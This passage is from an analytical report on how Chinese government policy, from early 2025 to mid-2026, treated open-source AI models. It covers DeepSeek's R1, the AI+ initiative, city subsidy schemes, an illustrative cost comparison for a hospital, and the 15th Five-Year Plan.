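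Competition pushed other companies in the same direction. A closed model has to be clearly better than the free ones to justify its price, and by early 2025 the free ones included Meta's Llama, Qwen and R1. DeepSeek itself used its rivals' open weights, training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, a technique called distillation, to produce small versions of R1 that could run on cheaper machines. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Moonshot, Z.ai and another startup, MiniMax, adjusted their strategies within months of R1. Baidu also turned to open releases in the same period. Hugging Face makes its money from hosting open models and has an interest in presenting this as a success for openness, but the release dates support its account.

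Liang seems to have kept the same reasons for openness after DeepSeek's success. In July 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, and that open source and revenue were compatible, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relied on a report in the state-owned outlet Yicai. He still described computing power as the company's biggest constraint. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of leaked minutes from the meeting, explains that the business customers who bring in most of the revenue must be paying for the API, since DeepSeek's licence lets any company run the models on its own machines for free. DeepSeek's own analysis from February 2025 had put the daily revenue of R1's API at about $562,000, well above the cost of running it.

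### What officials praised in early 2025

Liang must have been invited to Li Qiang's January 20 symposium before R1 came out, so the invitation could not have been the government's response to R1, although the symposium is often described that way. Meinhardt and colleagues connect the invitation to the attention that V3 had attracted among AI specialists, and describe it as the first major political recognition of the company. At the symposium, experts, entrepreneurs and representatives of education, science, culture, health and sports commented on the premier's annual report to the legislature, according to Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025). ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025) interprets Liang's presence as a sign that the top leadership had noticed a company that had until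 then kept a low profile. That is a fair interpretation, but it concerns DeepSeek rather than open source.

Xi met with private entrepreneurs on February 17, after R1 had become a global story. Six executives spoke, from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming group New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and Xiaomi. Liang attended but did not speak, according to Fortune (2025), which cited video footage and other media. Analysts saw the event as a symbolic end to the government crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020.

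The official account, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), is well over a thousand words long but does not mention open source, DeepSeek or AI. Xi promised private firms fair access to markets, easier financing, payment of overdue bills and protection from arbitrary fines, and told them to obey the law and serve the country. The meeting showed that private technology companies were back in favor, and DeepSeek was one of many beneficiaries.

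Officials first praised open source in connection with DeepSeek on March 4, the day before the legislature's annual session opened. The session's spokesperson, Lou Qinjian, was answering a question about the company. Lou called the work of DeepSeek's young team "commendable", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Lou also said that DeepSeek "adheres to an open-source approach" and that by spreading AI around the world it contributed "Chinese wisdom". Writing for state media, Fan (2025) claimed more broadly in *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach* that the breakthroughs of companies like DeepSeek had shown that an innovative, open and sharing approach was the right choice.

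Lou also responded to foreign governments' doubts about whether to trust the company. CGTN's *NPC spokesperson explains how China ensures data privacy, security* (2025) reports that Lou opposed "overextending the concept of national security" and turning technological questions into political ones. The praise for open source served the same purpose, since a model that anyone can download and inspect is easier to defend than an app that sends its users' data to servers in China.

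Zhou Hongyi, chief executive of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 and a delegate at the March meetings, said that DeepSeek's open-source strategy was helping to turn China from a follower in AI into a leader, according to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*. Zhou was speaking for the industry, not the government.

The premier's annual report carries more weight than a spokesperson's answer, because ministries take their tasks for the year from it. In the report's passage on AI, the Chinese government (2025) promised to support "the extensive application of large-scale AI models" and to develop AI-enabled phones, computers, cars and robots. The passage does not mention open source, and the report contains no commitment to it, although Liang, whose company became famous for open-sourcing its models, was present when the premier collected comments on the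 draft. The government also promised to use the "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide", the official English translation of the new whole-of-nation system, to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies.

Local governments responded more practically. A March 2025 report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues counted at least 72 local agencies that had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. Open weights made this possible by letting the agencies run the models on machines they controlled and adapt them to local data. ChinaTalk's analysis of the 2026 minutes calls much of this wave of adoption a fad, though some business customers stayed. The agencies were using a free model that worked, so their adoption is better evidence of official enthusiasm for DeepSeek than of a policy on how companies should release their models.

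### How far policy was responsible

Baidu long refused to publish its models even though it was part of the official open-source program, which is one sign that policy did not drive open release. Another is that Meta and Mistral released models though no Chinese plan applied to them.

Liang's interview points the same way. He explained open release in terms of staff, reputation and the speed of the field, and did not mention a plan or an official. But some of his aims sound like the government's. He wanted China to contribute new technology after decades of following others, and he thought Chinese chips were struggling because they lacked a technical community like the one around Nvidia. A founder who shares the government's goals may do what it wants without instruction, and an interview cannot show how he came to share them.

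Meinhardt and colleagues judge that state support contributed substantially to the development of Chinese open models but was not the only cause. Their evidence helps explain why Chinese AI succeeded in general better than why companies chose to publish their models. State-funded universities, for example, trained engineers for closed laboratories as well as open ones. The government contributed most directly to the decision to publish by letting companies make it themselves.

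The relationship changed after R1. A company deciding in the spring of 2025 whether to open its next model had heard the legislature's spokesperson praise open releases and could see government offices installing open models. It had also seen R1's effect on the market for closed models. Political and commercial pressures both favored release, and the decisions of Baidu and Moonshot that summer do not show which mattered more.

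Liang's later statements on the subject call for some caution. In an unofficial transcript of the 2026 investor meeting, which Momentum Asia (2026) translated and Liang has not confirmed, he says that DeepSeek has to earn a living because "the government won't give me a single cent". He was assuring investors that he took revenue seriously. Fortune (2026) reports that the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund had put money into the company by then. But the fund invested more than a year after R1, so the investment is weak evidence about why DeepSeek first published its weights.

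### Point 5 of the Action Plan

The World AI Conference released the Global AI Governance Action Plan on July 26, 2025, three months after Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI. The official English version (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025) has 13 points, on subjects from data and energy to standards and the United Nations. Point 5, on a "diverse, open, and innovative ecosystem", covers open source.

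The drafters first ask for **cross-border open-source communities**, groups of programmers in different countries who maintain and improve shared code. This plan addresses foreigners, whereas the 2017 plan mostly concerned sharing among Chinese institutions. Liu (2025), a Fudan University researcher, argues in the state media commentary *A new paradigm* that these communities and platforms would lower technical barriers and give developing countries a workable way to innovate in AI themselves.

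These communities would need **"secure, reliable open-source platforms"**, sites where people store and collaborate on code and models. The plan does not name any. The leading ones, GitHub and Hugging Face, are American, and other countries with reason to fear US sanctions might well want an alternative, as China did when it paid for Gitee. The text does not make clear whether "reliable" refers to that risk or only to good engineering. The stated benefits are economic: lower thresholds for innovation, less duplicated investment and easier access to AI services.

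An **open-source compliance system** would help users follow licences, copyright law and data rules. A February 2025 case shows why companies might want one. The Hangzhou Internet Court found the operator of an image-generation platform liable for contributory copyright infringement because its users had generated images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. Just Security explains that the operator had adapted an open-source model for particular uses, offered the result directly to the public and profited from it. Under the court's reasoning, modifying and selling a model creates duties that merely supplying the technology may not. The developer that publishes a model's weights, the company that fine-tunes them and the company that sells the product would all want to know their legal responsibilities in advance, but the plan does not propose how to divide them.

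The plan also proposes to "clarify and implement" **technical safety guidelines for open-source communities**. The official translation uses "secure" for the platforms and "safety" for the guidelines, but the Chinese is probably 安全, which covers both meanings, in both places. The guidelines could therefore concern malicious code hidden in shared software as easily as models with dangerous abilities, and the plan does not specify any test that a model should pass before release. Point 10, on AI safety in general, proposes risk assessments, tiered management and systems for tracing "AI services" to prevent misuse. Tracing a service is possible because its operator can keep records, but this does not work for a model file running on a stranger's computer, a case that point 10 does not address.

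The next item is the **sharing of technical documentation and API documentation**. Technical documentation can be valuable, and competitors learned a great deal from DeepSeek's papers on its model designs. API documentation is much less valuable, since it only tells programmers how to send requests to a system and read the replies. Companies with closed models already publish it because customers cannot use the product without it. A translation by Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, has "interfaces" where the official English has "API documentation", but an interface does not give users the weights either. The official English text never mentions model weights or open-source models. A reader who knew about R1 would think of them, and the drafters surely expected that, but a company that published only code and manuals would still fit the description.

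Point 5 ends by calling for compatibility between "upstream and downstream products" and for "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". Compatibility would help Chinese chipmakers, whose products are of little use until popular frameworks and models run on them. The word "non-sensitive" is the point's only explicit limit on what should be shared.

The plan does not define "non-sensitive", list sensitive technologies, or provide a procedure for settling disputes about them. One of its six principles is respect for national sovereignty, so presumably each government decides for itself. China could endorse all of point 5 and still forbid a company to publish a model with strong hacking abilities. Officials evidently did not regard R1 as sensitive, since nobody stopped its release and Lou praised it six weeks later. They could take a different view as models improve, for example if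 one threatened Chinese banks or power grids.

Other governments can use the same qualifier. American officials justify their export controls on the ground that advanced chips are sensitive, and point 5 does not require them to agree with China about what counts as sensitive. In March, Lou had accused others of stretching national security too far, but four months later the plan let every country, including China, decide for itself how far security extends.

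The plan does not bind Chinese companies. All four sentences of point 5 begin with "We need to", and the opening "calls on all parties" to act, including foreign governments, international organizations, businesses and individuals. Even after the plan was published, DeepSeek could have closed its next model without breaking a rule. That would have mainly harmed the government diplomatically, because it had just invited the world to rely on Chinese openness.

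### Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai

Li opened the conference the same day with a speech on AI as a public good for all countries, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) quotes a promise that China would "actively promote" the development of open-source AI and share its advances, particularly with developing countries. Li warned that technological monopolies and blockages would make AI "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises". Foreign listeners would easily have understood the blockages as a reference to the United States. He also called a shortage of chips and computing power a bottleneck.

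The official summary, which Geopolitechs translated, is milder and gives less space to open source. It groups Li's advice under three headings: sharing AI widely, joint research and governance. Open source appears once, under joint research, where China offers to work with other countries on breakthroughs and "increase open-source efforts". The summary omits the warning about monopolies and the remark about chips. Chinese officials looking to it for guidance would have found open source listed among several forms of cooperation, with no indication of which companies should publish what.

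According to the summary, Li coupled the offer with a warning that humans must keep control of AI however it develops, and that countries have yet to agree on how to balance development and safety. Li did not connect this warning to open release, and neither the speech nor the plan resolved the problem that no authority can recall the most widely shared models.

Still, the speech and the plan gave new prominence to China's offer to supply open-source AI to others, which Xi's 2023 initiative had made in a single line. By 2025 the offer was credible because foreign developers were already using DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models.

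### The American plan of the same week

The Trump administration released America's AI Action Plan a few days before the Shanghai conference. The plan is best known for its promise to "remove red tape and onerous regulation" and its aim of American dominance in AI. It also has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, whereas the Chinese plan does not explicitly mention weights. The White House left developers to decide whether to release their models, but said the federal government should create a supportive environment for open ones, partly by helping startups and academics get computing power. It also said that open models could become global standards, and it wanted those standards to be American.

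In July 2025 the American and Chinese governments both favored open models and left the choice to companies, so official support for openness was not distinctively Chinese. A Geopolitechs comparison of the two plans finds that both promote an open innovation ecosystem and that they differ mainly on governance. The American plan stresses US leadership in setting standards, while the Chinese plan makes the United Nations the main channel and gives priority to helping developing countries. The American plan also recommends actions to federal agencies, which makes it closer in function to a Chinese State Council Opinion than to the Shanghai proposal.

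The word "open" in a diplomatic text is a poor guide to a government's view of open-weight models. In February, at an AI summit in Paris, China joined 57 other countries in calling for closer coordination on AI governance. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's appeal for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, and American officials at the summit warned against excessive regulation. Five months later, the same American administration explicitly endorsed open-weight models.

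The two countries differed more in what their companies did. Meta had led the world in open weights with Llama, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold access to their best models without releasing the weights. Chinese companies released models much closer to their best. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 open models from five Chinese laboratories above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in a December 2025 ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The leading Chinese models were statistically tied with the top closed models from the United States, though such rankings can be manipulated and measure conversation better than harder work.

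The United States is thus an example of a government encouraging the worldwide spread of its country's open models, while the industry's most capable systems stayed closed, on company servers.

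## The AI+ initiative and its support for open source, August 2025 onward

On August 26, 2025, a month after the Shanghai conference, the State Council published *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called Document No. 11. The State Council addressed it to every provincial government and central ministry and gave open source its own section. It is therefore a much better guide to what Chinese officials must work on than the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which was aimed at foreign audiences.

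### From a slogan to a program

The name "AI+" dates from March 2024, when the government's annual report to the legislature promised to "launch an AI Plus initiative" in a sentence that also covered big data and industrial clusters. The official notice that day, Xinhua's *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024), is one sentence long. *What's Next After the Two Sessions for AI in China* (Xu and Castro, 2024) compares the name with "Internet+" in 2015 and "Smart+" in 2019, and reports that the government had not yet provided specifics. Delegates to the annual meetings made many suggestions, including one from Zhou Hongyi, the 360 chief executive who would later praise DeepSeek, that the country establish several national open-source models.

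Some cities acted before the State Council published the details of the AI+ initiative in August 2025. Beijing's planners finalized the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024) on July 18, 2024, and Hangzhou's city government issued a package of AI subsidies that cites the initiative by name. Some of the content in the State Council's version was therefore already local practice.

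Document No. 11 names six fields in which officials should spread AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods (including work, schools and health), governance, and global cooperation. It then lists eight supporting capabilities: better models, data, computing power, conditions for building applications, open source, skilled people, policy and law, and security.

The main numerical targets are for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, notes that the State Council did not say how to measure this rate. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* takes the first target to mean that over 70% of people in China will use such products daily. But the rate could also mean the share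 of firms using them, or the share of new phones and cars with AI built in, and officials may report whichever number looks best. None of the targets concerns how capable Chinese models are or how close they are to the frontier.

### The open-source clauses, line by line

Section 11 of the document, on open source, is four sentences long.

The State Council starts with support for open-source AI communities, "the gathering together and openness of models, tools, and datasets", and high-quality projects. Unlike point 5 of the Shanghai Action Plan, this sentence explicitly mentions models. "Gathering together" suggests a library where developers can find them in one place. China already has such a library, ModelScope, which resembles Hugging Face. It holds more than 140,000 models and has over 20 million users, according to China Services Info's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice*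 (2026).

It is less clear what "openness" requires. CSET's translation uses that word, while Geopolitechs uses "open release", which sounds more like publishing files for download. A platform that let customers use models without downloading them might satisfy CSET's looser wording. The science ministry's 2019 rules on AI platforms already accepted an open interface as a form of sharing.

The second sentence calls for ways to evaluate and reward contributions to open-source projects, and encourages universities to count them toward students' course credits and in the recognition of faculty achievements. This could matter a great deal to a young academic, who may spend a year maintaining shared code and have no paper to show for it. Such work is hard to evaluate, because downloads and "likes" are easy to count but also easy to inflate, and a small repair to widely used code can be worth more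 than a whole new project.

The next sentence expresses support for companies, universities and research institutes exploring "inclusive and efficient new models for open-source applications". "Models" here means ways of operating, such as business models, not AI models.

Section 11 ends by calling for an open-source technology system and community "open to the world", with internationally influential projects and development tools. Unlike the industry ministry's 2021 software plan, which had a similar aim, Document No. 11 sets no numerical target or deadline for this.

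The State Council mentions open source again under global cooperation, where it describes AI as an international public good. It tells officials to "push for AI technologies to be open-source and accessible" and to help countries of the Global South build up their AI capabilities. Premier Li Qiang had made much the same offer in Shanghai a month earlier, but ministries have to carry out the State Council document. It doesn't assign the open-source instruction to any particular ministry.

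Under section 14, officials should strengthen the security of algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications, and guard against problems such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. They should also set up systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and manage AI by category and grade. Section 13 adds that they should "optimize" existing security assessments and filing procedures. Neither section mentions open source or explains how to monitor a model after people have downloaded it. Grading by risk would let regulators treat a powerful open model more strictly than a weak one, but the State Council left others to define the grades.

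Document No. 11 does not require companies to publish the weights of any model, including frontier models. Section 11 contains no budget figure, and Section 13 promises more government money for AI in general without giving an amount. Section 11 also names no responsible agency. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates the initiative as a whole, and regions adapt it to local conditions. The document sets no deadline for provincial officials to support open source, whereas the 70% goal has a target year.

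### Why wide adoption favors open weights

The State Council did not explain why a program for spreading AI needs open source, but the reasons are not hard to reconstruct.

The most obvious advantage of open models is price. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell access to it and at what price. Any cloud company can offer an open-weight model, and since these companies did not pay to train it, competition pushes the price toward the cost of running it. Low prices matter more to a government that wants nearly everyone to use AI than to one that only wants the best laboratory. Zhong Junhao, secretary-general of Shanghai's AI industry association, told Xinmin Weekly (2026) that using a model in China costs a tenth to a twentieth as much per token as in the United States. Zhong speaks for the industry, and open weights are only one possible reason for the difference.

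Open weights also help companies that build AI products for particular industries. A software firm that knows the steel business usually can't afford to train a large model, but it can adapt a free one and sell the result to steelmakers. A country that wants specialized AI in hundreds of trades needs many such firms.

Chipmakers also benefit, because they can test a published model on their own hardware and adjust their software until it runs well. StepFun, a Shanghai startup, released the weights of a video model and a speech model in February 2025. Li Jing, a StepFun vice president, told Xinmin Evening News (2025) that cloud companies, developer communities and chipmakers immediately began adapting the models on their own initiative. Such work could make Chinese chips useful to more buyers while the best American chips are hard to get.

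But AI can be widely adopted without open weights. An API is quicker to set up and suits a small business with no technical staff, and the government can subsidize access to closed models too. The models also need to be good and cheap, but they don't have to be the best. A developer could publish last year's model, keep this year's to itself, and still help China reach its 70% adoption target.

### A hospital's choice

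These considerations can conflict, as in the case of a hospital that wants a model to summarize patient records and draft discharge letters. It expects 20,000 requests a day. Because records are long, each request uses about 9,000 tokens, for a total of 180 million tokens a day, or about 66 billion a year. The hospital can pay for an API or download an open-weight model and run it on an on-site server. All prices below are invented round numbers for illustration.

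| Yearly cost (illustrative) | Paid API | Downloaded model on own server |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | 263,000 yuan, at 4 yuan per million tokens | Free |
| Server | None | 400,000 yuan (1.6 million yuan spread over four years) |
| Electricity and maintenance | None | 100,000 yuan |
| Engineers' time | Negligible | 300,000 yuan |
| Total | 263,000 yuan | 800,000 yuan |

On these numbers, the free model costs three times as much as the paid one. But the server's cost hardly changes with use, while the API bill grows with every request. The two would cost the same at 200 billion tokens a year, about three times what the hospital needs now, if the server could handle that load. A hospital group sharing one server among several sites might use that many. The comparison also slightly favors the server, because the most capable open models need far more hardware than 1.6 million yuan would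 buy. The hospital would probably run a mid-sized model on its server, but could use a larger one through the API.

Data control may matter more than cost. A hospital that uses the API sends patient records to the supplier and has to trust the supplier's security and its promises about how it uses them. Running the model on its own server keeps the records in-house, but the hospital's staff then have to protect them, and they may be worse at it than a large cloud company.

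Customization is another reason to download a model. The hospital can fine-tune it on its own past letters and keep the resulting file. Some API suppliers also offer fine-tuning, but the adapted model stays on their servers and they can retire it. A hospital that has spent months checking a model's medical summaries will not want the supplier to replace it overnight. However, a downloaded model won't improve unless someone installs a new one.

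As a compromise, the hospital can pay a cloud company to run an open-weight model. Its records still leave the building, but if the supplier raises its prices or closes, the hospital can run the same model elsewhere.

A local subsidy could make the API even cheaper relative to the hospital's own server. Beijing E-Town, an industrial district in the south of the capital, gives out 100 million yuan a year in "model vouchers". According to its guide for applicants, *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, a voucher repays half of a contract, up to 5 million yuan, whether the buyer uses an API or has a supplier install a model on the buyer's own machines. If the hospital qualified, its API bill would fall to about 131,000 yuan. Its own server would still cost 800,000, because the voucher doesn't cover hardware or staff, and downloading a free model involves no contract to repay.

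E-Town also requires that the model service be on file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A tool that only the hospital's own staff use would probably not need to be on file otherwise, since the 2023 measures cover services to the public. The district is in effect using money to extend the filing system to models the law might not cover.

A factory faces a similar choice about its process recipes and photographs of defects, and the government has published advice for factories.

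### The AI + Manufacturing opinions

The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies, including the NDRC and the internet regulator, turned part of Document No. 11 into a program for factories. They adopted MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) on December 25, 2025 and published it on January 7, 2026. It contains far more numbers than Document No. 11. By 2027 the agencies want three to five general-purpose large models deeply integrated into manufacturing, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications that other factories can copy.

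They also call for China to have a "globally leading open-source and open" ecosystem by 2027. The phrase "open-source and open" comes from the 2017 AI plan, but it now plainly covers models, since the section on open source lists them alongside datasets and agents. That section calls for a "globally influential" ecosystem, which is easier to achieve than a "globally leading" one, and neither goal has a stated measure. China's open models were already ahead of the best American open model in the user ranking that Meinhardt and colleagues examined the same month.

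The more practical items are meant to get open projects into use. The agencies want open-source licences written specifically for AI, as part of what they call a new "rules-based order" for open-source AI. Licences such as Apache 2.0 were written for software, and they do not settle every question about a product made of code, weights and training data. The agencies also want cloud companies and suppliers of industrial AI to work more closely with open-source communities, so that factories can buy open projects as supported products. They also mention developer conferences and campus tours, which the OpenAtom Foundation has run since 2023 to recruit students.

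An appendix advises companies on how to adopt AI, and they could follow all of its advice with a closed model. It encourages them to start with cloud services, because these are quick to set up and require less investment. Companies with good digital foundations and strict data security needs can use their own computing equipment. When choosing a model, companies should prefer mature solutions already tested in industry and consider the model's origin, flaws and protections. MIIT advises starting with better prompts and with retrieval, in which the system looks up company documents before answering, and then moving gradually to fine-tuning.

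Access to a model's weights would help most in the specific cases the appendix describes. For quality inspection, it recommends fine-tuning a model on a small set of labelled defects. For production scheduling, it recommends adjusting all of a model's parameters, which a company can do for itself only if it has the weights. The agencies also promote "all-in-one machines", servers with a Chinese model already installed, for buyers who want to run a model on site without setting it up.

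The opinions set no new budget. The agencies plan to use existing funding channels and the national AI investment fund, and they encourage local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers".

### What the cities pay for

Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, was paying for open release before R1 existed. Under its July 2024 measures, the city picks up to ten companies that contribute a lot to the community and whose models rank high in downloads and performance, and gives each 200,000 to 1 million yuan. The measures also raise the city's budget for compute vouchers to 250 million yuan a year. Even if all ten companies received the maximum, the open-source awards would total 10 million yuan, or 4% of one year's voucher budget.

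Shanghai followed on a larger scale in July 2025, a month before Document No. 11. Its measures provide 600 million yuan in vouchers for renting computing power, 300 million for using models and 100 million for buying training data. A separate award of up to 5 million yuan goes to influential open-source communities and to open-source models and datasets with many downloads. The official English version, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2025), applies "open-source" only to the datasets, but the Chinese text applies it to the models as well.

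Two weeks before the measures came out, the commission invited open-source communities and products to apply, in *上海市经济信息化委关于征集本市2025年度人工智能开源社区与开源产品的通知* (2025). A general community needed at least 10,000 registered developers. A model or dataset needed 10,000 downloads across all platforms, documentation and continued maintenance. Applicants had to name the licence and report downloads, likes and copies. The commission did not ask whether the training code was public or whether the model was the company's best, so a small, widely downloaded model could qualify as easily as a frontier one.

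In the last week of December 2025, Shanghai and Beijing both announced plans for open source. Shanghai wants more than 200 high-quality projects, one or two internationally influential communities and over three million developers. It also plans a platform for overseas users, according to Jin's *Shanghai Unveils Plan for China's First Open-Source Platform Targeting Global Users* (2025). Jin gives the deadline as three to five years, while China Daily's *Shanghai unveils action plan to boost establishment of open source system* (2025) gives it as 2027. Beijing's plan for 2026 to 2028 aims for ten internationally influential projects and 100 industry models in use, Yang reported for Xinhua in *北京将实现100个行业大模型落地应用*.

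| Place and date | Direct support for open source | Broader AI vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, July 2024 | 200,000 to 1 million yuan each for up to ten companies | 250 million yuan a year for computing |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Up to 5 million yuan for influential communities, models and datasets | 1 billion yuan for computing, models and data |
| Shanghai, December 2025 | Up to 20 million yuan for a project to build basic development tools | No figure |
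| Beijing, December 2025 | Part of the purchase price when an open-source product first meets a need in a key industry | E-Town district: 100 million yuan a year for models |

The vouchers are by far the larger sums, and they go to users of AI whether or not the models are open. Shenzhen's scheme works the same way. In *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南*, the city's science bureau offers to cover up to half of a contract for computing power, to a maximum of 10 million yuan per applicant a year. Hangzhou varies its rates to favor Chinese hardware, covering up to 30% of the cost of computing on domestic equipment and normally up to 20% on other equipment. It offers no comparable bonus to developers that publish their weights.

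The open-source awards are small for a leading developer. Hangzhou's maximum award equals roughly six hours of the revenue that DeepSeek estimated for R1's API in early 2025. The money could help a university group or a young startup more.

Shanghai first responded to Document No. 11 on September 1, 2025, six days after the State Council published it, when the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2025) invited companies to apply for funding under the AI+ initiative. The notice opens by citing the document's six fields and eight supporting capabilities. The list of projects it will fund includes language models with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), chips, data, robots and model security, but not open source. Shanghai already had a separate open-source award, which may explain the omission, but companies that win funding for a trillion-parameter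 model don't have to publish its weights.

### Whether companies and universities changed course

Most of the important Chinese developers had chosen open release before August 2025, so Document No. 11 can't have caused those decisions. The Shanghai companies are a good test because their city offered the most money. MiniMax published the weights of its MiniMax-01 models in January 2025 and StepFun followed in February, about five months before Shanghai announced its awards. MiniMax vice president Liu Hua told Xinmin Evening News that open release advances the industry and draws more developers to large models. Liu did not mention a subsidy, but an executive might not bring one up with a newspaper.

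The releases continued afterwards, with DeepSeek publishing V4 in April 2026 and CGTN (2026) reporting upgrades to Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi around the same time. The policy may have helped, or the companies may have kept doing what had been working for them. Stronger evidence of influence would be a developer that opened its models only after a city offered to pay, or one that wanted to close its models but kept them open to stay in official favor. The published record contains no clear case of either.

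Official statistics are inconclusive. CGTN put downloads of Chinese open-source models at more than 10 billion in April 2026. An MIIT official gave the same figure in July in Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026), so the two reports can't be used to measure growth between those months. Download counts also include repeated and automated downloads. The same official said that AI's penetration rate among major large and medium-sized enterprises was over 30%. That figure is not comparable with the 70% target, which concerns devices and agents, and it doesn't show how many of those companies use open models.

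There is little public evidence that universities have acted on the clause about course credit. The Ministry of Education co-signed the manufacturing opinions four months after Document No. 11, and their passage on open source mentions campus tours but not credit or faculty evaluation. Shanghai promised in its December plan to strengthen open-source education at universities, which could mean anything from a lecture series to new promotion rules.

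Local governments have begun to fund open source openly. Their fastest response came in March 2026, to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets users give an AI agent tasks through ordinary chat apps. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, drafted a support package for OpenClaw developers (Longgang Media Convergence Group, *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'*, 2026). At least seven local governments announced funding within days, and a district in Hefei offered up to $1.4 million (The Decoder, *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies*). In July 2026, the Hangzhou government invited developers worldwide to compete for 5 million yuan (Hangzhou government, *Hangzhou launches global AI open-source competition with generous prize pool*, 2026).

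Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reports that Tencent, Huawei, Moonshot and Z.ai all launched their own versions of OpenClaw within a week, using Chinese models and processing data locally or on servers in China. Agents count toward the 70% target, so local officials had a reason to join in that had little to do with open source. OpenClaw connects chat apps to a language model, which can be open or closed.

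## The 15th Five-Year Plan and Xi Jinping's speech on AI, October 2025 to July 2026

While cities were funding open-source projects, the central government was preparing the 15th Five-Year Plan, which will guide Chinese policy until 2030. The Communist Party's Central Committee agreed on recommendations in October 2025, the State Council expanded them into the full Plan, and the legislature approved it in March 2026. The premier delivered the annual Government Work Report at the same session. In Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping gave his most detailed speech on AI so far. The report, the Plan and the speech each have only a sentence or two on open source, and foreign observers have drawn very different conclusions from them.

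### Open source in the documents of March 2026

EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an unofficial English translation of the finished Plan, begins with a statement that the government compiled the Plan in accordance with the Central Committee's recommendations. But ministries now have to work with the wording on open source in the two March 2026 documents.

In the 2026 Government Work Report, the premier claimed that Chinese models had "spearheaded the development of the global open-source AI ecosystem" and promised to "support the development of open-source AI communities". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics quotes the report in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. The 2025 report's passage on AI did not mention open source. The promise of support gives ministries something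 to do, unlike the praise that the legislature's spokesperson gave DeepSeek in 2025.

The task itself is modest, however. The text Chorzempa quotes describes China's open-source leadership as already achieved, and its only promise is to support communities. Officials could keep that promise by paying for a code-hosting site or a conference, even if no company released another model. Johanna Costigan, another contributor, summarizes the report's aim more broadly, as ensuring that Chinese models lead the global open-source ecosystem.

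The Plan has two sentences on open source, both in chapter 13, which covers spreading AI and other digital technologies through the economy and society. In the first, the government says it will "strengthen the open-source ecosystem and refine the mechanisms supporting its operations". This sentence ends the chapter's first section, after chips, industrial software, smart farming and help for small firms. The second is under global cooperation in a box summarizing the AI+ initiative, and says the government will "accelerate the development of globally open-source technology systems and community ecosystems".

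The odd phrase "globally open-source" probably reflects the wording of Document No. 11, the State Council's 2025 text on AI+, which called for an open-source technology system and community "open to the world". If so, the planners repeated existing policy in a higher-ranking document and left out most of the detail. Document No. 11 mentioned models, tools and datasets, and suggested course credit for students who contribute to open projects, while the Plan refers only to systems, communities and an ecosystem. The Plan's section on AI models, in chapter 12, covers algorithms, agents and the evaluation of models' abilities, but not whether companies should publish their models. Chorzempa notes that nothing in the Plan stops a company such as Alibaba from becoming more closed.

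Local governments are writing their own plans to match the national one. Chongqing's planning commission has published a draft AI+ plan for 2026 to 2030 with a section on a citywide open-source ecosystem. That section is about one page long, compared with about four pages for the chapter on keeping AI secure and controllable.

### Stronger language for chips

The Plan's most forceful language on technology is in chapter 8, where the government promises to use "unconventional measures" (often translated as "extraordinary measures") to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The chapter opens with a commitment to improve the new whole-of-nation system.

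| Subject | Place in the Plan | What the government undertakes to do | Means it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, basic software and four other fields | Chapter 8, section 1 | Achieve "decisive breakthroughs" | "Unconventional measures", special staffing, open competitions for projects, prizes, subsidies paid after results |
| Open-source ecosystem | Chapter 13, section 1, last sentence | "Strengthen" it | Unspecified supporting "mechanisms" |
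| Open-source systems and communities for the world | Chapter 13, box on AI+ | "Accelerate" their development | None |
| General AI | Chapter 12, section 2 | Explore "pathways" toward it | None |

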